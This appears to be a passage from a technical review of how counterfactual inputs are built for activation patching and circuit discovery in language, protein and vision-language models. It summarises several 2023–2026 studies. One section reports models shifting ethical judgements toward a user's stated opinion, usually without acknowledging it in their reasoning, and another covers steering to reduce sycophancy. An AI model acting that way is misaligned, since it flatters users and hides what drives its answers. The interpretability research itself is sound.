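3. Attribution patching scores every connection at every token. This includes the connections through which an attention head reads from earlier positions.
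4. The program adds up the scores for each connection within a span, or between two spans, and averages the totals over all prompts.
5. It builds a circuit from the highest-scoring connections, starting at the model's output and working backwards.
6. To test the circuit on a prompt, it converts the spans back into tokens, keeps every connection that the circuit includes, and ablates the others.

In the earlier example of averaging, the head would now score 0.6 at the subject span instead of 0.3 at two separate positions.

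The spans have to match distinctions the target model makes. The paper used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write schemas from 15 sample prompts and apply them. In one version, Claude's input also included a mask marking the tokens that most affected the target model's output, as measured by gradients. Claude put all four digits of the start year into one span without the mask, but with it separated the century from the last two digits, as the human schema did.

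In the best of three attempts for each setting, at least 92% of prompts received a valid division. On average, at least 81% of the spans matched a human's labels. Circuits from the masked schemas were about as faithful as those from human schemas, meaning they predicted the same token as the full model about as often.

On the year task, position-aware circuits in GPT-2 small achieved similar faithfulness to position-blind ones with orders of magnitude fewer connections. They were also smaller at high faithfulness on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on the gender-bias task in Llama-3-8B. Part of the difference comes from counting each connection in a position-blind circuit once per token, so on the 12-token year prompts a connection counts 12 times even if the model uses it at only one position.

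The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so ABBA and BABA sentences need separate schemas and separate circuits. Putting both names of the first clause into one span would allow a single schema but mix the indirect object with the subject. Scores can still cancel inside a long span.

Spans also align only different examples in a dataset, while the subtraction within each pair still goes token by token. The paper's edits to names and years keep the two prompts the same length, but a pair like the Space Needle and the Golden Gate Bridge would need padding or another remedy before step 3.

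### Keeping the response fixed

Some experiments need prompts of different lengths because the edit adds a whole sentence. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studies how a user's opinion affects a model's judgement of an ethical dilemma. Both prompts tell a story and ask whether its author is in the wrong. Just before the final question, one prompt adds "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

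This sentence lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models often didn't mention the sentence in their reasoning. In 500 responses from each model, a keyword search followed by manual checks found explicit acknowledgements in 4 of Gemma's and 113 of DeepSeek's.

Im and colleagues align the runs by keeping the response fixed. The model writes a response to one prompt. They then run the model on each prompt followed by that response, and compare its next-token predictions at every point. The 40th token of the response is the same in both runs and follows the same 39 response tokens, so they can patch its activations from one run into the other even though its absolute position differs. The final question also has the same wording in both prompts.

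There is no single answer token to score, so they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The recovery is the share of the original divergence that a patch removes:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{KL_{\text{patched}}}{KL_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

To choose where to patch, they trained a small network to make the predictions under one prompt match those under the other by adding a correction to the residual stream at each token. Training compares predictions only over the shared response, so the prompts don't need to align. In DeepSeek, this network recovered 47.8% of the difference, while a version trained to reproduce the other run's activations recovered 20.4%. Many of the most influential corrections were at the final question and at tokens with little meaning of their own, such as indents, line breaks and punctuation.

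They then tested these locations with ordinary activation patching. Patching the question together with the whitespace or punctuation tokens recovered 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Across the sets of tokens they tried, recovery was about 2.3 to 8.1 times as high as when they patched the same number of random tokens. The patched states come from positions shifted by the length of the added sentence, but the same is presumably true of the random tokens, so the shift alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

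A response written for one prompt may be unnatural after the other. Im and colleagues partly address this by using responses to both prompts and training their network in both directions. Because the response text is fixed, the experiment also can't measure how changing one word would have altered the rest of the response.

More than 80% of the difference remained after patching, possibly because the user's opinion has no counterpart in the other prompt, so there is nothing to patch into the opinion's tokens. Patching clean states from the prompt without the opinion into the run that includes it leaves the opinion in the context, where later layers can still read it directly.

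## Proteins and images: corrupting inputs that are not text

Token alignment is much less of a problem with proteins than with text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and protein language models read each amino acid as one token. Any amino acid can therefore replace any other without shifting the rest of the sequence. This makes it easy to try several corruptions on the same inputs, as Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues did in *Induction Meets Biology* (2026). Images are harder to corrupt because they have no vocabulary to pick a replacement from.

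### Filling a gap from a repeated segment

Many proteins contain the same segment twice, sometimes with a few mutations. Pomerants and colleagues masked one amino acid in one copy and had two protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, predict it. In their example, the masked copy is `RLRHQLSFYG_PFALG` and the other copy is `KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG`. The correct answer is V, which is at the same position in the other copy.

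ESM-3 filled 99.8% of the gaps correctly in random sequences with exact repeats, 99.0% in natural proteins with exact repeats, and 79.0% in natural proteins whose two copies differ in up to half of their positions. Both models read in both directions, so a change in one copy can alter the internal states at any position, including earlier ones.

To approximate how the model would behave without a repeat, they corrupted only the copy without the gap, in four ways:

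- Nearest substitutes replace each amino acid with the one that scores highest in BLOSUM62, a standard table of how readily amino acids replace one another in evolution. The new amino acid tends to be chemically similar.
- Most unlike substitutes use the lowest-scoring amino acid instead.
- Masking puts a mask token in place of each amino acid.
- Shuffling keeps the same amino acids but changes their order.

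For all but shuffling, they corrupted 20%, 50% or 100% of the segment.

| Corruption | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest substitutes | `KLRHQLSYYGIAFSLG` | `KLRHQIAYFGISYALA` | `RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA` |
| Most unlike substitutes | `KLRHQLSPYGRAFWLG` | `KLRHQDWPDGRWPALI` | `CDCCCDWPDIRWPWDI` |
| Masking | `KLRHQLS_YG_AF_LG` | `KLRHQ____G___AL_` | `________________` |
| Shuffling | | | `QLFHYGARFLKLSAVG` |

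Each corruption leaves something different unchanged. ESM-3 has a neuron that responds strongly to both V and its nearest substitute, I. Replacing V with I may barely change that neuron's value at this position, which would hide its role, but replacing V with R, the least similar substitute, should reveal it. Shuffling hides components that only register which amino acids the segment contains. Masking removes the identity of every amino acid it covers. A row of mask tokens is probably less disruptive here than it would be for most language models, because these models were trained to fill in masks.

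### A control for the damage

A corruption might lower the model's score just by damaging the input, even if the model doesn't use the damaged part. Pomerants and colleagues therefore also applied each corruption to a control segment outside the repeat. This segment is as far from the copy with the gap as the second copy is, but on the other side, so distance from the gap doesn't bias the comparison. They left out sequences with no room for a control segment.

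Every corruption of the repeat lowered ESM-3's accuracy, and the probability it gave the correct amino acid, substantially more than the control did. Corrupting the whole segment had the largest effect, but replacing half of its amino acids with the least similar substitutes had nearly as much. The 20% corruptions had less effect. All the effects were weaker in natural proteins than in random sequences, probably because the rest of a natural protein contains other clues to the missing amino acid.

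The same control would work for text. A researcher who adds noise to "Space Needle" could add the same noise to an unrelated phrase of equal length elsewhere in the prompt. If this reduces performance just as much, the original drop is little evidence that the model relies on the subject in particular. This control tests the corruption, whereas Lu and colleagues tested the patch by patching in activations from a different fact.

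Pomerants and colleagues used their control only to compare predictions, but a researcher could also run a patching sweep on the control pair. Components that respond in both this sweep and the main experiment are probably reacting to damage in general. As with answer-preserving pairs, the researcher would have to report raw changes.

### Circuits from different corruptions

Pomerants and colleagues then searched for circuits in ESM-3 using four of the corruptions: full nearest substitution, full masking, shuffling, and 50% substitution with the least similar amino acids. They ranked attention heads and MLPs with a version of attribution patching that averages gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. For each corruption, they looked for the smallest circuit with 85% faithfulness, measured by the log probability of the correct amino acid. They used 500 sequences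 to find each circuit and another 500 to test it, and repeated the procedure five times.

The most similar substitutes gave the smallest circuits at every level of faithfulness. At 85% faithfulness, these circuits contained about 14% of ESM-3's components for exact repeats and 17% for approximate ones. Circuits found with the least similar substitutes had about as many components for exact repeats but more for approximate ones.

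The test itself could favour nearest substitutes, because components outside the circuit take their values from the corrupted sequence. After a swap of V for I, those values still contain some information about the kind of amino acid that was there, so the circuit has less to restore. To check how far each circuit depends on its corruption, Pomerants and colleagues also tested it with the other corruptions. The small circuits stayed about as faithful as the larger circuits that those corruptions had produced, so the larger circuits probably include components that the task doesn't need.

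The circuits also overlapped heavily, with those from nearest substitutes largely contained in the others, especially for approximate repeats. This overlap is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than the faithfulness test, because a larger circuit contains more of any smaller one by chance, and the approximate-repeat circuit from nearest substitutes includes almost every MLP.

Pomerants and colleagues had also used BLOSUM62 to label neurons that respond to groups of similar amino acids, so a corruption built from the same table might have favoured those neurons. When they repeated the neuron search for approximate repeats with shuffling instead, they recovered 83.29% of the original neurons and 73.5% of those matched to BLOSUM62 groups or other biological groups. Some of this loss may be ordinary variation between samples, since with nearest substitutes alone, only 3,394 of the 9,461 neurons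 that appeared in at least one of the five runs appeared in four or more.

In this experiment, the choice of corruption affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it revealed. That is reassuring, but all four methods corrupt the same segment and so remove much the same information. In the indirect-object sweeps, changing different names revealed different heads. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) instead keeps the protein sequence fixed and moves the mask from the first position in the clean prompt to an internal one in the corrupted prompt. This pair can expose components that detect where a protein starts, which the repeat pairs hide because their mask never moves.

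### Noise on images

A vision-language model divides an image into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector. LLaVA places these vectors in the same sequence as the text tokens. BLIP keeps them separate, and its text tokens draw information from them through cross-attention. Neither model has a "puppy" image token to exchange for a "goat" one, since a puppy covers many patches and looks different in every photograph.

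Using noise avoids this problem because it needs only the original image. In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) adapted Meng and colleagues' method to BLIP, using questions about colours in photographs. For each image, they drew one sample of noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, and multiplied all 577 patch embeddings by it. About 42% of such multipliers are negative and their typical size is about 5, so the result is very unlike a normal image embedding.

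They then restored the state of one text token at one layer. In the part of BLIP that reads the question, only the last of 12 layers had a large effect. Palit and colleagues suggest that the model may not use the image until then, or that the last layers override earlier ones. The override could happen because later layers can still read the noised image patches through cross-attention and undo a repair made at an early layer.

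As with text, noise disturbs everything at once, so a patch that helps with a question about a brown cow could be restoring the colour, the cow, or just a readable image. The results also depend on the strength of the noise. Palit and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 30 and found that the average effect fell overall, but not steadily, and was negative at some settings.

### Pairs of images that differ in one meaning

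Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, introduced NOTICE, which replaces noise with semantic image pairs. For example, the clean image might show a puppy and the corrupted image a goat, both lying on grass. The question stays the same and offers both animals as answers, so swapping the images changes the correct answer. They built pairs from three existing datasets and tested BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

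| Dataset | What differs | Example | BLIP accuracy | LLaVA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | Subject, verb or object | Puppy or goat | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| MIT-States | State of an object | Modern or ancient building | 44.6% | 67.8% |
| Facial Expressions | Emotion | Happy or angry face | 66.1% | 79.3% |

Some accuracies are below the 50% expected from guessing because answers had to match exactly, including capitalization and verb form. Golovanevsky and colleagues patched only samples that BLIP had answered correctly, 500 per dataset, with the right option first in half of them. Their BLIP results on SVO-Probes therefore apply only to the one-sixth of questions that it answered correctly.

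Patching the MLPs showed strong effects in the middle layers with image pairs, but only in the last layer with noise. Golovanevsky and colleagues count this in favour of image pairs, partly because earlier studies had found middle layers important. That argument is somewhat circular, since a method isn't more reliable just because it gives the expected result. A task with a known circuit would be a better test.

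Photographs whose labels differ by one word, such as puppy and goat, can also differ in background, lighting and pose. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that vision models are robust to such variation. They also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint part of the clean photograph, for example replacing the sand under a seated man with a chair. The edited pairs kept more of the scene fixed and gave very similar patching results, so the backgrounds probably had little influence on which layers stood out.

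Image generators can introduce faults, such as extra fingers. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks for stray changes by marking the region that should change, then requiring enough difference inside it and little outside. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) instead pairs each prompt with a random one that has a different answer, to find circuits for visual and textual versions of a task. Random pairs are easy to make but can't isolate a single property of the picture.

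In BLIP, three cross-attention heads had unusually large effects on all three datasets. Head 3.0 links a word to the patches that show the object. Head 5.3 usually attends away from the object. Head 0.11 reduces attention to a few uninformative patches that otherwise dominate. Only head 3.0 had unusually large effects under both image and text corruption. In LLaVA, the heads with unusually large effects under both types of corruption only reduced attention to uninformative patches.

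The text corruption does not closely match the image swap, however. It replaces both options in the question with wrong ones, so "puppy" disappears and neither option fits the picture, whereas the image swap leaves both candidate answers in the question. The effects in BLIP reached 20% when the image changed and 6% when the text changed, and Golovanevsky and colleagues infer that BLIP relies more on the image. But the gap could come partly from the design because, as with the indirect objects, restoring a signal may do little when the answer it should select is missing.

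### Noise and image pairs on the same task

Experiments with noise don't always find that the last layer matters most. In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat whether an object was in a picture and found strong effects from attention at the last token in the middle layers. They added the noise to the picture instead of its embeddings, so the vision encoder could process it as a grainy image, which may have disrupted the model less.

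Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) compared image pairs and noise more directly in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, using both on the same tasks in Qwen3-VL-4B. Some of their pairs are simple drawings that differ in one feature: the shape, its position, or its relation to a second shape. For positions and relations in photographs, they mirrored the image to swap left and right. To test recognition in photographs, they paired pictures of different objects and used the same question for both.

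They ran the model on one image and, in every layer, replaced the states at the question's tokens with those from a run on a different image. The image tokens kept their own states. The image being processed was the other member of the pair in one version and random noise in the other.

| Task | Answers that followed the patch, image pair | Right answers recovered, noise image |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, drawings | 0% | 100% |
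| Position, drawings | 0% | 100% |
| Relation, drawings | 98% | 100% |
| Recognition, photographs | 3.3% | 81.9% |
| Position, photographs | 89.9% | 95.8% |
| Relation, photographs | 91.4% | 94.9% |

For recognition, the pairs suggest that the model doesn't use the image information in the question's tokens, while the noise results show that those tokens contain enough to answer. Both can be true because the image tokens in a pair still show a different object, and the last token gets that information directly from them. With noise, the image tokens have no such information to provide, so the model uses the question's tokens instead. Salazar and colleagues conclude that image pairs reveal the route a model normally uses and that noise can activate a backup.

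As with the long lists of people and objects, the pairs show only which source prevails when the two conflict. Still, a researcher who used only the noise image would have concluded that recognition works much like spatial relations.

Mirroring also causes a visual version of the alignment problem. The number of patches stays the same, but a patch that showed the cup may now show the wall. Salazar and colleagues avoid this by patching all the image tokens together, so they can't tell which part of the picture mattered.

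Researchers still use noise. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied it to all the visual tokens of five models, using 1,000 questions for each model about objects that weren't in the picture. They found components that supported "no" when the model answered correctly but "yes" when it hallucinated the object. Some of this reversal follows from the design, because the clean run favours "yes" when the model hallucinates, so restoring its states should tend to move the noised run towards "yes". Pairing a picture that contains the object with one that doesn't would at least give the two runs different correct answers.

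### One image with two prompts

A researcher can avoid image editing by keeping the picture and changing the question. In half of their safety dataset, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues pair one image with two prompts that differ in a single word. For a picture of a railing at the edge of a drop, "Can I stand behind the railing?" is safe and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" is not. Another pair asks about extinguishing a "wood" fire or a "petrol" fire. Two annotators checked that the image and both prompts were harmless on their own, so that the danger came from the combination. There are 57 such pairs, and the researchers patched a pair only if the model's processed inputs differed at exactly one token.

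Because the picture comes before the changed word, a sweep can't show where the model represents the railing or the drop. The changed word also has its own associations, so a component that associates "petrol" with danger regardless of the picture could have an effect. As with proteins, it would help to add a control that pairs the same two questions with a picture for which both are safe, such as a railing on level ground. Components that respond equally with that picture probably track the word rather than its combination with the image.

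*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) also uses one image and two prompts, but to study conflicts between the image and the model's prior knowledge. For an image of a blue strawberry, one prompt calls for the colour shown and the other for the usual colour. Because both runs process the same image, the experiment targets components that select between the image and prior knowledge. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) instead patches between an image with an altered colour and its normal version. This can also expose the components that carry the colour itself.

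## One task, many templates: how far a set of pairs generalises

In the safety study, two annotators checked each one-word edit by hand, which is feasible for 57 pairs. Most patching studies use hundreds of pairs, so researchers write a few sentence templates and use a program to fill the slots. This keeps the tokens aligned and ensures that the prompts in each pair differ only in the way the researcher chose. But all the pairs share whatever the templates fix, so a circuit found with them may explain only how the model handles one kind of sentence.

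Even the behaviour may not extend beyond the template. Rai and colleagues found that GPT-2 small picks the right name in about 99% of ordinary indirect-object prompts. Accuracy fell to 68% when a filler sentence about Mary came between the two clauses, and to 61% when three people went to the store and two of them gave a drink to the third.

### Counting templates as well as prompts

A set of template prompts is a sample at two levels, because the researcher chooses some templates and then some words to put in them. Suppose a head's patching effect varies between templates with standard deviation $\sigma_T$, and between prompts from the same template with standard deviation $\sigma_P$. With $T$ templates and $n$ prompts from each, the standard error of the average effect is

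$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{Tn}}$$

If $\sigma_T = 0.2$ and $\sigma_P = 0.3$, the standard error is 0.20 with 600 prompts from one template, but 0.05 with 40 prompts from each of 15 templates, which is also 600 in total. A researcher who treated the 600 prompts from one template as independent would report an error of about 0.01, which is far too small for any claim about the task in general. The 0.20 and 0.05 figures both assume that the templates are a random sample of the ways to phrase the task, and handwritten templates rarely are.

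### Narrow changes to explore, wide changes to confirm

Heimersheim and Nanda advise exploring with small changes and confirming with broad ones. This advice follows from how patches behave in each direction, which they illustrate with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize".

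If the corrupted prompt replaces both "Nobel" and "Peace" with random words, restoring the head's clean output has no effect, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". A sweep from clean to corrupted therefore finds only the neuron. If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel", restoring the head's clean output brings back "Prize", so the sweep finds the head too.

Patches in the other direction have the opposite problem. When both words are replaced, corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the answer, so the experiment identifies every part but doesn't show which word each one depends on. Narrower changes therefore make the first kind of patch more sensitive and the second kind more selective.

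Confirming a circuit requires changing many properties of the prompt, because any property that the two prompts share still reaches the circuit unchanged. But changing many properties within each pair doesn't make the dataset varied. If every first clause mentions two people, replacing all three names in the prompt doesn't change that, so the test can't show whether the circuit would work with three people. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching provides no evidence about behaviour outside the prompts used.

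### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

Rai and colleagues tested how far circuits generalise by writing 32 versions of four tasks. Some versions change the complexity, such as adding three numbers instead of two. Others change the syntax, such as the order of the names, or the vocabulary, such as "Person X" in place of "Mary". For each version, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 to test it. They studied GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on the tasks it could do.

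The corrupted prompts follow a different rule for each task:

| Task | Clean prompt | Change in the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | A random name replaces the second "John" |
| Entity binding | A list that puts the medicine in box D and the rose in box C, then "Box D contains the" | The question names a box that isn't in the list |
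| Addition | 10 + 50 = | An unrelated sum, 27 + 13 |
| Sequence completion | David Mary Hanna Sam Tom David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary Hanna Sam | New names replace "Hanna" and "Tom" throughout |

These rules affect which connections end up in the circuits. In entity binding, the list is identical in both prompts, so a circuit can omit the connections that process it and still receive the right values. The sequence rule is meant to break the repetition, but in the printed example the same new name replaces "Hanna" both times, so the sequence still repeats and has its own right answer. Connections that only match the two occurrences can carry corrupted values at both places and still produce a match, so the circuit may leave out much of the matching step.

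Each circuit consisted of the 5% of connections with the highest attribution patching scores. Rai and colleagues then compared pairs of versions that differ in one respect, testing each version's circuit on the other's prompts. They counted a failure when a circuit was less faithful on those prompts than the other version's own circuit, by more than a margin for noise.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
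|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 comparisons, so the totals mostly describe that task. Some of its failures were large. In Qwen, with lists of eight boxes, the circuit for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models retrieve items at the ends of a list differently from items in the middle, which is an independent reason to expect some differences of this kind.

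Rai and colleagues also measured the overlap between circuits, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.45 for pairs of circuits that transferred neither way, 0.55 for one way and 0.54 for both. Overlap is therefore little help in telling whether transfer works in one direction or both.

### When a wide dataset hides a mixture

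Adding more versions to the dataset can hide the problem instead of fixing it, because a circuit can pass a wider test by combining two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from two tasks, addition and entity binding, in equal numbers and looked for one circuit in Llama. It scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the circuit found from addition alone, and 0.70 on entity binding, where the circuit found from entity binding alone scored 0.60. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit were also in one or both of the separate circuits.

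Their alternative is to group the prompts before looking for circuits. The method calculates attribution scores for each prompt separately and keeps the connections that account for 99% of the total. It then compresses each prompt's pattern of connections to 20 numbers and clusters similar prompts. Ordinary circuit discovery then runs on each cluster.

The clusters separated different tasks perfectly. For the seven pairs of versions that transferred in neither direction, at least 87% of prompts fell into clusters dominated by one version, compared with 50% for random grouping. The clusters' circuits divided clearly by version in four of the seven pairs, while random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

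Rai and colleagues seem right to treat the clusters as hypotheses. The attribution scores come from clean and corrupted prompts, so clustering can't separate prompts by a computation that the corruption leaves unchanged.

### Rare words and common words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the template fixed and varied only how common the words were. In their copying task, the model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and must predict the target. In four conditions, all the words in a sequence come from a single frequency band, and the four bands are matched for word length. A fifth condition draws on all four bands in proportion to how often the words occur in the training data. The five conditions, each with three fresh datasets, were run on five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters,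 which gave 75 circuits.

The corrupted prompt replaces the five repeated words with random words from the same frequency band. The target is still in the sequence, but no repeated words point back to it, so this pair can reveal the components that match the repetition. Because the replacements come from the same band, a component that only registers how common the words are should have a similar value in both runs, and the pair should not reveal it.

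The circuits looked different. In the four larger models, those for rarer words were consistently bigger. But circuits from different bands overlapped almost as much as circuits from two datasets in the same band:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
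| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

The last column tests whether the connections found for only one condition do anything special for it. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions share, added those unique to one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{mean gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the condition the connections came from}}$$

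In Pythia-1.4B, the extra connections raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and by 73.3 on the others. They were also unstable, since only 1% of them appeared in all three datasets. Connections shared by at least three of the five conditions alone recovered 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70M parameters.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the model has several interchangeable routes for the same computation. The search algorithm removes connections one at a time, and small differences between datasets determine which route remains. Similarly, the choice of corruption affected the size of the protein circuits more than their function.

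Another of their tests is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. They copied the residual stream at the last position from a sequence in one band to a sequence in another, and in the four larger models the output followed the source at least 94% of the time. But in three of these models the best layer was close to the top, where the state may already contain the finished answer. A finished answer would transfer whether or not the two bands use the same mechanism.

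Their control is more convincing. They trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, disabling attention heads or MLPs confirmed that the two rules used different components. The same search then found circuits for the two rules with an overlap of 0.21, and the connections unique to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in a case designed to have them.

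### What would decide between them

Most of these results are compatible. Rai and colleagues often changed what the model has to do, such as finding the eighth item instead of the first, while Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words. The studies agree where their tasks are most similar, since all nine of Rai and colleagues' sequence-completion comparisons transferred both ways.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret structural differences between circuits. Rai and colleagues take limited overlap, together with failed transfer, as evidence of different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits with an overlap of 0.37 that work on each other's data, and they regard overlap alone as insufficient evidence.

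One-way transfer also fits both interpretations. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% of the more common sequences right, while circuits from the more common bands got 71.7% of the rarer ones right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Size can't explain the 86 one-way cases in Rai and colleagues' study, which gave every circuit in a model the same number of connections.

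Rai and colleagues didn't measure how much transfer varies between circuits found for the same version, because they found only one circuit per version. Their noise margin comes from resampling the test prompts, so it doesn't include the variation from repeating the search on fresh data. A decisive experiment would find several circuits for each version and test all of them on every version. If circuits for the first and eighth boxes fail on each other's questions much more than two circuits for the eighth box do, the difference comes from the model rather than the search. The researcher could then add the connections unique to the eighth box to the shared ones and check whether they help only on questions about that box. It would make sense to start with the seven pairs of versions whose circuits transferred in neither direction.

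Both studies would also need to use the same metric. Rai and colleagues measure the logit difference, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly measure accuracy, and a circuit can lose much of its logit difference while still ranking the right answer first. The test should also restore only the chosen connections. When Bayat Makou and colleagues instead restored every output of each included component, the accuracy of the shared connections rose by 22 to 85 points, enough to make very incomplete circuits look good. Finally, the corruption should stay constant. Rai and colleagues replace two names in the three-person prompts but only one in the ordinary prompts, which could account for some of the difference between those circuits.

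Counting mechanisms by similarity alone gives a number that depends on the chosen cut-off. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* divides addition into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, and compares how Gemma-2-2B's connections rank in importance on each type. The types form about five families with a minimum correlation of 0.6, but only one with a minimum of 0.4.

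### Changing only the contrast text

In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed set of target prompts, which show a behaviour, with different contrast texts. Their method uses sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal state into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. It links features in successive layers if they are active together and point in similar directions, and keeps the 30 links whose frequency differs most between the target prompts and the contrast text. Subtracting the average direction of the linked features during generation reduces the behaviour. The contrast text serves much the same purpose as a corrupted prompt, although the method does no patching and the links only approximate causal influence.

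The experiments covered two behaviours in Gemma-2-2B: toxic continuations of web text, and sycophancy, here the tendency to choose the multiple-choice answer that matches the user's stated opinion. The table gives the overlap with the original set of links and the drop in each behaviour's probability.

| Contrast text | Toxicity, overlap | Toxicity, fall | Sycophancy, overlap | Sycophancy, fall |
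|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New sample of the same kind | 0.82 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) | 0.36 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 0.07 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

For toxicity, using unrelated web pages gave almost entirely different links but fairly similar steering. The final direction is an average over many features, so it changes less than the list of links. With OpenWebText the steering effect was about 30% smaller, but scores vary so much between prompts that the difference could be chance.

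For sycophancy, the method failed completely when the contrast text was unrelated. Saadatinia and colleagues explain that the method can't isolate sycophancy if the contrast text isn't multiple choice. Every feature of the question format then counts as a difference, and these features probably fill the 30 places. But in the second row, a new sample of multiple-choice questions also removed most of the effect, which the format can't explain. When the researchers reshuffled the target and contrast sets together, the effect was 0.073, so the weak result may come from something particular to that new sample.

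### Doing without pairs

A program can generate corrupted prompts by swapping names or roles, but some behaviours have no obvious equivalent swap. For example, it is hard to see how to change one relevant property of a paragraph of helpful advice while keeping every other token the same. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses paraphrases instead of corrupted prompts to look for circuits.

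The method takes five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts per task and calculates the gradient of the task's loss, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights. Averaging over the paraphrases cancels much of the variation due to wording. The method then finds the few directions that account for most of the remaining variation across prompts, separately for each layer's attention heads and MLP. A head ranks highly if its layer's gradients agree across prompts and the head contributes a large share of those directions.

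On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the rankings were about as good as those from attribution patching. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the top ten heads were all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found.

With paraphrases, the researcher gives up control over which variable the experiment traces. Paraphrases of an indirect-object prompt keep the names, the roles and the need for a name as the next word, so the ranking can mix components that handle any of these. A name swap would pick out the components that respond to the names. Zhang and colleagues have to separate out general-purpose components afterwards by comparing tasks. They found nine components that mattered across most tasks, nearly all in the first three layers.

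A gradient also isn't an intervention, so Zhang and colleagues still use clean and corrupted prompts to test their rankings. They describe the method as a complement to matched pairs and suggest using it to choose where to patch. All twelve tasks already have such pairs, so the experiments don't yet show how well the method works on the natural text that motivates it.
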